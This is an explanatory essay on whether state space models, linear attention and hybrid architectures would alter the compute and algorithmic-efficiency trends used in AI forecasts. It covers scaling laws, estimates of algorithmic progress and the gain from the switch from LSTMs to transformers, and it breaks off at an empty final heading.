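# Would state space models and other alternatives to the transformer change the compute and efficiency trends behind AI forecasts?

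## Transformers, state space models and the quantities forecasters track

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all large language models of the past several years are transformers, a design that a Google team published in 2017. Since about 2021, researchers have also built state space models and related designs, whose computing requirements grow more slowly than a transformer's as the text gets longer. Some recent systems combine these designs with transformers.

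Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate growth in the computation developers use for training and growth in what each unit of computation achieves. The measurements of both trends come almost entirely from transformers. A different architecture might leave these trends unchanged, add a one-time jump in efficiency, or speed up progress from then on. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions and two short formulas.

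### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training means running text through it and adjusting them to improve its predictions. The loss measures how poor the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. At a loss of 2 nats (the units of the natural logarithm), the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about one in seven.

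Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers (FLOP) in a training run. For transformers a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a transformer takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule by counting operations. In the forward pass, each token uses nearly every parameter once, in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud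 and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compares the rule with a full count for six smaller models and finds ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

The 6ND rule omits the compute a transformer uses to match each token against the tokens before it. This compute depends on the length of the text, and the alternatives to the transformer reduce it. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, puts it at six FLOP per token, times the sequence length, the width of the network and its number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this term because most of their training runs used contexts of only 1,024 tokens. Even so, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) identifies it as the only non-negligible source of error in 6ND.

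### Full notes or a single page

Attention does the matching. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of the earlier tokens, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This lets the network use a name from thousands of tokens earlier when it processes a pronoun.

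Suppose someone has to read a long contract and then answer questions about it. She could copy out every sentence and, at each new one, look back through all her notes for anything relevant. She loses nothing, but the notes keep growing, so the thousandth sentence takes a hundred times as much checking as the tenth. Doubling the length of the contract quadruples the total checking, because there are twice as many sentences and, on average, twice as many notes to check for each. Or she could keep one page of notes and rewrite it after every sentence. Each sentence then takes the same effort and the notes stay the same size, but she can't recover anything she left off the page.

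While a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in a KV cache that grows with every token. State space models and their relatives instead keep a block of numbers of fixed size, called the state. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, treat the choice between them as one about compression. Attention is effective because it does not compress the context at all, but for the same reason it needs a lot of memory and compute. A model with a fixed state needs less of both, but it is only as good as its compression, and such models are known to be weak at recalling exact details from far back in the text.

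### The recurrence and its variants

Nearly all the fixed-state designs share one pair of equations:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜhₜ

At each token, the model decays the old state and adds information from the current input, xₜ, then reads its output from the new state. The factor aₜ sets how much of the old state remains, bₜ sets how the input enters, and cₜ sets what the model reads. If aₜ is 0.9 at every step, whatever entered the state twenty tokens ago has faded to about 12% of its original strength.

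Chips can process many tokens of a training text in parallel because each update only multiplies the old state and adds to it. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which dominated language modelling before the transformer, had to process a text one token at a time. The newer designs are usually called "linear models" because their total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

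The variants differ in what they allow a, b and c to be. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, the first structured state space model. S4 uses the same values at every step, so the whole recurrence can be computed as one convolution (a fixed weighted sum over past inputs), which a chip can run on a full text at once. Mamba makes the values depend on the current token, so the model can store a name and skip the filler around it. This rules out the convolution, so Gu and Dao had to write a special algorithm for graphics processors. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) presented Mamba-2, which reduces the decay to a single number per step, making the core layer two to eight times faster but slightly less expressive. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) restores some expressive power: each update also draws on the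 previous token's input, the state can rotate as well as fade, and the hardware does more arithmetic per step. Rotation is useful because a state that can only fade cannot flip back and forth, which it must do to track whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones.

Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, arrives at the same recurrence by modifying the transformer's attention. It removes the softmax, so the model can sum the products of keys and values in a matrix of fixed size, without decay. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which extends linear attention with a decay and a "delta rule" that overwrites the value stored under a particular key.

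The delta rule helps when a text updates an earlier fact, for example by saying that Ann's office is room 12 and later that she has moved to room 30. Plain linear attention stores both rooms under the same key and returns a blend of the two. Mamba-2 can fade room 12, but only by fading everything else in the state equally. The delta rule removes what the state holds under "Ann's office" and writes the new room in its place. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with decay because the delta rule alone is slow to clear out a whole topic once the text has moved on.

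A hybrid mixes linear layers, which keep a fixed-size memory, with some full attention layers, which store keys and values for every token. Three linear layers to one attention layer is a common ratio, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it with Gated DeltaNet. The paper reports that in its 7-billion-parameter design, one full attention layer holds 512 MiB of keys and values after about 32,000 tokens, or 128 MiB in a common memory-saving version. A Gated DeltaNet layer holds about 1 MiB, however long the text. New linear layers are now also tested at larger scale inside hybrids. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), for example, compares three of them within a model of 31.6 billion parameters that keeps a small number of attention layers. In *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a plain-language account of their work, the Mamba-3 team predict that language models will mostly use linear layers together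 with attention. If they are right, forecasters need to consider a partial replacement of the transformer, which would shrink the growing cache without eliminating it.

### The Chinchilla formula

To compare architectures one needs to know how loss depends on resources. The standard answer is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 transformers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training data, D. A and B are coefficients, and α and β are scaling exponents.

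Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the original values. They rebuilt much of the data from a published chart and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their refit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With Chinchilla's own N and D, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Only the last two terms can be reduced, and they are already small, so a difference of a few hundredths in loss can represent a large difference in compute.

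Developers can also use the formula to split a training compute budget between parameters and tokens. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla; the refit gives about 20. According to the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it hardly changes when α and β are nearly equal, as they are here. A ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often deliberately go far beyond it because a small model trained on many tokens is cheap to run.

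For forecasting, it matters whether a new architecture lowers a coefficient or improves an exponent. If an architecture cuts the coefficient B by a tenth and leaves the rest of the formula alone, a model of a given size reaches the same loss with about 25% fewer tokens, and so about 25% less compute. The saving is larger than a tenth because dividing B by k divides the tokens by k^(1/β). (Merrill and colleagues describe a k-fold cut in a coefficient as a k-fold saving in resources, but the formula they use to project token savings gives k^(1/β).) The saving is the same 25% for small and huge runs, so the lower coefficient shifts the curve only once.

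A change in an exponent, by contrast, produces a scale-dependent gain. If β rose from 0.366 to 0.40, the token saving would be about 1.8 times as large for a run where the transformer needs a trillion tokens as for one where it needs a billion, and it would keep growing with scale. Each further increase in compute would then be worth more than the old trend implies.

The exponent is also the harder of the two to establish. Researchers fit these laws to small models and then extrapolate, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less accurately the further the predicted runs are in compute from the runs used for fitting. A slight difference in exponent between two architectures has most of its effect far from the fitted runs, where the formula is least accurate.

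### Where architecture enters a forecast

An architecture can change the resources needed to process a token in training, how much the model learns from that token, or the resources needed to generate a token after training.

The compute needed to process each token is a term in the compute formula. A linear layer removes the part of it that grows with text length, so the same number of FLOP can train on more tokens or train a larger model. Some of the gain may not show up in FLOP counts. Mamba-2's speed-up over Mamba came largely from using modern chips' specialised matrix-multiplication units, so a forecaster who counts operations rather than hours or dollars would miss most of it.

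The coefficients and exponents in the loss formula describe how much the model learns from each token. This, along with any saving in compute per token, determines the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. Forecasters multiply physical compute by these gains to get "effective compute".

Neither formula includes how efficiently a model generates tokens, which affects the price of using the model and the number of copies that a given stock of chips can run. This efficiency also affects training to some extent, because reinforcement learning has models generate huge numbers of trial answers, as the Mamba-3 paper notes.

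These quantities can move separately. One version of Mamba-3 does extra arithmetic in every update, which slows training but raises average accuracy on a set of language tasks by 1.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The time to generate a token stays about the same, because the chips would otherwise be partly idle while data arrives from memory. The best-known number in the Mamba paper, a throughput five times that of a transformer of similar size, applies to generating text, so it is not evidence of a change in training trends.

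## How efficiency gains are counted in forecasts of AI progress

To put a new architecture into a forecast, someone has to express its benefits in the unit that the forecast already uses, which is almost always training compute. Suppose an old method needs C_old FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C_new. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

effective compute = physical training compute × the gains accumulated since a reference date

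An example with invented numbers:

Reaching a certain loss takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP with 2023 methods and 2 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, a fourfold gain in efficiency.

A developer who spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the 2025 methods has 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, in 2023 terms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the efficiency gain as a function of scale, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method with C FLOP. Forecasts usually replace this function with a single number, which is safe only if the gain on a small run also holds on a large one.

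Efficiency gains measured separately can't simply be multiplied to get their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7×, but a model with all of them gained only 7.9×. If a paper reports a 1.5× efficiency gain for a new kind of layer over one baseline, part of that gain may disappear once other improvements are in place.

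### Growth in physical compute

Physical compute is the better-measured component of effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1×, a figure for notable AI models in general. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, recommended 4× to 5×.

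These differences compound, so five years of growth at 5× a year multiplies compute by about 3,100, while five years at 4.1× multiplies it by about 1,160. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the higher rate to project that developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the trend lasts.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. On Epoch's dashboard, training costs rise 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, which together imply that compute grows about 5× a year. The dashboard has no rate for software progress, where most of the effect of a new architecture would appear.

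Forecasters estimate growth in effective compute by multiplying the yearly gains from hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses 1.5× a year for hardware and 2.5× for investment, and arrives at a deliberately conservative total of 10× a year. That leaves about 2.7× a year for algorithms, which is close to the best-known estimate in the field.

### The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress

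That estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula mainly to other researchers' published results. The reasoning is that if a 2020 model uses a fraction of the parameters and data of a 2017 model but reaches the same loss, something other than scale must have improved.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" collects more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 that were tested on WikiText or Penn Treebank, standard collections of Wikipedia articles and older English text. For 231 of them, it has all the data its formula needs: test loss, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper, so that a single group's work doesn't count too heavily.

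They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters and tokens with "effective" versions that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If β′ were 0.7, the same training text would count for about twice as much each year, because e^0.7 is about 2. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The team tried around 90 versions of this model and judged them by how well each predicted the performance of language models left out of the fit.

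Ho and colleagues estimated in their preprint that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the conference version, they estimated about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months means an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year, which most people round to 3×.

The best-known figure is a total gain of 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called it a naive extrapolation and noted that nothing in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000×. The total is also extremely sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. Over nine years, halving the required compute every 22 months gives a gain of about 30×, while halving it every 2 months gives about 10^16×, though Ho and colleagues distrust the fast end of their interval. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so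 on a logarithmic scale slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute came from using more hardware for longer.

The fit's main weakness for a question about architecture is that it treats LSTMs, other recurrent networks, a few state space models and transformers as one population, using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to transformers. Ho and colleagues also could not separate better algorithms from better training text. Their preferred version treats progress only as a multiplier on parameters and data, but versions in which the scaling exponents change over time predicted the held-out models about as well. The data therefore can't show whether the field collected many one-time savings or found methods that improve faster with scale.

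### An objection, and some newer estimates

The formula assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good software. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objected that software quality differs between labs, and that labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes the gains from better methods to the data, and progress looks too slow. If good methods allow a lab to use less data, progress looks too fast. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether a moderate correlation between software quality and data use was positive or negative.

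Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the real estimate is too high. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the whole trend were off by that much, efficiency would have grown by about 12% a year instead of nearly tripling. Whitfill calls this a first pass and warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

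Labs seem to differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61× as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The improvements that all developers share come to 7.5× in total, while compute at the frontier grew by close to 5,000×. On these numbers, the variation that Ho and colleagues left out could be larger than the shared progress.

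*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, placing 179 models on a single scale of capability based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Capability at the frontier rose by a further 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. But the 0.168 comes from just twelve models, and the result varies widely by generation. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×.

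The highest figures come from measuring how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher found a median reduction of 16× a year and settled on 20× as an overall expectation for the year ahead. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and reach an old level of performance with less compute. Distillation does not by itself take anyone past the larger model's performance.

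Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho uses an example to show how misleading a trend based on a few models can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection may be devastating and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but doubts it is a coincidence that several different methods all give gains of several times a year. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This covers both pretraining, which is the main training run, and post-training, which is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow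 it.

| Source | How it measures progress | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to published losses | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | none given for the total |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores against compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Compute for already achieved capabilities | 20× | 2× to 200× |
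| Epoch AI's review | Ho's judgement of the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Physical compute is growing 5× a year, so Ho's range implies that effective compute is growing by between 10× and 250× a year. A one-time halving of training compute from a new architecture would be very hard to detect within that range.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 2024 estimate, pooling it with three others. One of those, 3.22× a year, comes from the falling price of running open models. Cheaper text generation could raise that rate without saving any training compute.

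### How much of it is architecture?

A rate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models themselves have changed. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At 10× a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a different attention mechanism and a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the network, but no one thinks such changes produce a millionfold gain in efficiency.

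Better training data could fill much of the gap. An earlier essay, which Ho cites as the best argument for this view, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which has a nearly identical architecture but is far less capable. The essay attributes the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Its author admits to arguing mostly from experience, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see which change matters more.

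In September 2026 two researchers published a small version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText in 2019 to OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb in 2025. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 dataset cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

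Over six years, the 12.0× gain from data works out to about 1.5× a year, and the 3.7× gain from models to 1.24× a year. The model gain includes better optimisers, initialisation and learning-rate schedules, so architecture itself probably contributed less. Changing data and recipe together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or roughly 15× in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44×, so here too they overstate the combined gain.

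There are good reasons not to apply the three-to-one ratio to frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, fifty million times the largest compute budget in the experiment. The researchers suspect that small models benefit more from clean data, because they have little capacity to waste, and that some model improvements help only at large scale. They also point out that much work on architecture and systems makes larger runs possible. An innovation that keeps a huge run from failing may be essential yet save no compute in a small one. The datasets were mostly different selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment also leaves out expert-written and synthetic data, as well as the gains from reinforcement learning.

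The experiment is also limited as a test of state space models, because every recipe was a transformer and every run used a context of 2,048 tokens. Linear layers save the most on long texts, so the experiment would have missed most of their advantage even if one of the recipes had included them.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), reaches a similar view of architecture by sorting past improvements into categories. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as architecture and optimisers, have raised efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself. Mixture-of-experts accounts for perhaps 2× or 3× of that. Byrnes puts data improvements in a separate category, and does the same for changes that can't sensibly be measured as efficiency gains, such as training models to reason at length.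 Engineering for particular hardware can also bring large savings, but only up to a limit, because chip utilisation can't exceed 100%.

Byrnes also includes a category for innovations that make long contexts practical, mostly by shrinking what attention has to store. He writes that these seem very important, but he could find no good estimate of how much extra compute would give the same benefit. Linear layers and hybrids belong at least partly in this category, so the usual estimates are least informative about the kind of improvement these designs offer.

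As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600×. Byrnes suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from hardware-specific engineering and 8× from data. The total comes from the training costs, but the split is a guess by Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in training language models. Still, it shows that costs can fall dramatically without a dramatic change of architecture.

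The share of efficiency gains attributed to better data depends on how progress is measured. Byrnes notes that better data probably improves scores on benchmarks and in applications more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text. The 2024 estimate is based on such prediction, so data may explain less of that trend than of the newer, benchmark-based ones. Gundlach and colleagues, who also use prediction error (loss), attribute most of the gains they can account for to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better balance between parameters and training data, two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

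### Counting a new architecture twice

A trend that spans past changes of architecture already allows for future ones. Ho and colleagues' 2024 sample had 103 transformers and 127 other models, so their yearly rate averages over the arrival of the transformer and the years around it, when less changed. Anyone who extends that rate into the future assumes that comparable improvements will continue. Some forecasting tools make this assumption explicit. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, for example, defines algorithmic progress as improvements in "algorithms and architectures" and uses the historical rate from computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, as its baseline.

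A forecaster who extends such a trend and then multiplies by another 2× because hybrids are on the way counts some of the same progress twice. At 3× a year, four years of software progress come to 81×. Suppose new architectures supply a fifth of that progress on a logarithmic scale, roughly the share Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer. The 81× then already includes 81^0.2, or about 2.4×, from new architectures. If a hybrid saved 2× during those years and there were no other architectural advance, progress would fall slightly short of the trend, and the forecast should come down a little. If the hybrid saved 10×, the forecast should rise by a factor of 10/2.4, or about 4.

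The size of the allowance is uncertain because it depends heavily on one event, the introduction of the transformer. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the trend without transformers and got a doubling time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Because the interval includes negative doubling times, the estimate does not rule out that efficiency was getting worse. So there is no reliable measure of how fast efficiency was improving before the transformer, or of how much the transformer raised the average rate.

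The problem is also smaller for some trends than for others. The benchmark-based estimate of 2025 and the data experiment of 2026 almost exclusively compare transformers with other transformers. Their rates include gains from better attention and mixture-of-experts but almost none from replacing the transformer, so a forecaster who starts from them has a better case for adding a gain from replacement separately.

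Hardware creates a further risk of double counting. Byrnes imagines a company that keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more of them, and the figure drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5× improvement in software. But its total FLOP have grown in line with the number of chips, and a forecaster who tracks training compute has already counted that growth. The hardware-driven part of Mamba-2's speed-up over Mamba likewise belongs with growth in physical compute, because it lets a developer perform more FLOP per dollar.

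## What the move from LSTMs to transformers did to the trend

Language modelling has changed its dominant architecture once in the period covered by forecasters' data, moving from LSTMs to transformers in the years after 2017. If the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a fixed factor, it produced a one-time gain in the efficiency trend, and a successor might do the same. If its advantage grew with the size of the training run, it has kept adding to efficiency as runs have grown. Some of the progress that appears to come from a steady flow of new ideas would then come from using the transformer in larger runs.

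### Estimates from published results

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, tested it on translation. Its larger model beat every earlier single model at translating English into French, with less than a quarter of the previous best model's training compute. That ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the new model was also better. Calculating that gain requires finding the point in the transformer's training run at which it matched the older model.

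*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares the training compute that transformers and older translation systems needed to reach the same performance. A smaller transformer, whose full training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, matched a 2014 system called Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. Seq2Seq had taken 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, so the efficiency gain was 61×. Seq2Seq was three years older than the transformer, however, and the same method gives a gain of only 9× against GNMT, a Google translation system one year older than the transformer. Both older systems used LSTMs, so much of the 61× came from progress already made with LSTMs.

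Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the gain at 20× to 50×, again from translation. They divided the training compute of older systems by that of the transformers that matched or beat them. Their upper figure compares a transformer that took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP with an ensemble that took 1.2 × 10^21. The 50× is weak evidence about the move from LSTMs, because the ensemble consisted of convolutional networks rather than LSTMs, and training several models takes more compute than training one.

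Ho and colleagues estimated the gain for language modelling itself. They added a factor to their formula that lowers the reducible part of the loss by a fixed percentage if the model is a transformer. In the preprint the reduction is 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2× as much compute (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). In the conference version it is 5.4%, or 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×). On a logarithmic scale, 9.6× is between a fifth and a quarter of their 22,000× total, or nearly two years of progress.

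Representing the gain from transformers as a single factor leaves almost no room for it to grow with scale. The preprint's estimate is 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× at 10^25, and the difference comes from the shape of the formula. Ho and colleagues warned that the gain might depend on scale, and that tests on longer texts might favour the transformer more.

They also tested whether progress sped up when the transformer arrived, by letting the rate change at the start of a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the change when they set it at 2017, but usually only slightly faster when they set it at any other year from 2016 to 2020. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The test had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

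Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless cite Ho and colleagues for a gain of 60×. They probably took this from a passage where Ho and colleagues introduce their own estimate and mention, as an example, the 61× that Hernandez and Brown found for translation. Gundlach and colleagues use the 60× to check their own figure for 2017, which is 77× in the revised paper. That figure is close to 60×, but it is eight to eleven times what Ho and colleagues actually estimated.

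### The small experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures themselves. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid one modern improvement at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. Most improvements were small. A newer activation function saved about 1.2×, a newer way of encoding word positions about 1.4×, and a better learning-rate schedule less than 5%. Only the changes to the optimiser and to the placement of the normalisation step saved close to 2×.

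They then undid four improvements at once to get something like the transformer of 2017. The modern version was 1.33× as efficient as this "retro" one, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part may do worse in a modern design than it did in its original one, like a Model T engine in a modern car.

The modern transformer's total advantage over an LSTM was 7.9× at this scale. Dividing by the 1.33× gain from later refinements leaves about 6× for the 2017 design, so the change of architecture mattered far more than the refinements, even in tiny models. Including other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, tokenisation and better data still gave a total under 100×, far below 22,000×.

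To see whether the missing gains appear at larger scales, they trained LSTMs and transformers at eight widths. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and about 11 million. All of them learned from web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter, and both types got equal effort in tuning the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 nats as the loss that no model can remove, then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

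LSTM: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.067

transformer: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.093

With ten times the compute, an LSTM's reducible loss falls by 14% and a transformer's by 19%. An LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to get the same 19% reduction, since 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. Within the experiments, that advantage grew from 7.9× to 29×.

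The retro transformer and a transformer trained with an older optimiser both had nearly the same exponent as the modern transformer. In these runs, the later improvements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, and only the switch from LSTMs to transformers made the curve steeper.

### From small runs to the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the training budgets of later years. At 2017 budgets, the transformer's gain is about 77×. By 2023, all the innovations they consider give a combined gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain, including 72% from the change of architecture. This is about 350× for the architecture, 3.7× for the other scale-dependent change and 2.6× for everything else.

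The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and data should grow about equally. The two recipes give similar results near 10^20 FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute above that scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching recipes using the Chinchilla formula, without training any models.

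Several different totals are in circulation because the paper has changed:

| Gain over the LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest scale compared | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Largest scale compared | 26× | 29× |
| Extrapolated to 2017 | 91× | 77× |
| All innovations, extrapolated to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The abstract for Gundlach and colleagues' presentation at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives the first version's total of 6,930×. The first version also extended the curves to 2025, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which gave 21,400×. The "over 20,000×" at 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* comes from that figure.

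The revision raised both measured gaps slightly, but a modest change in the slope of the curves was enough to halve the 2023 total.

### The choice of reference model

If a newer model's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute each time. The developer's algorithms improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs grow. The yearly improvement is 0% when the reference is a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, because the gain over that model stays at 2×.

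The developer has invented nothing in either case, yet after five years the first measure would show an elevenfold gain in efficiency. A forecaster who counts that gain as software progress and projects it separately from compute is partly extrapolating the growth in physical compute a second time. If the compute budget stopped growing, this part of the software trend would stop too.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates the size of this effect using figures from the first version. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. Had compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155× came from the switch to the transformer, so a trend measured among transformers since then, with compute held fixed,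 would be much slower.

The 0% in the example may be too low, however. Gundlach and colleagues took a fixed 2× gain for mixture-of-experts from other papers, while Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain is 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20× at 10^20 in the other. These estimates conflict, but if either study is right, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers also grows with compute.

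### How well the extrapolation holds up

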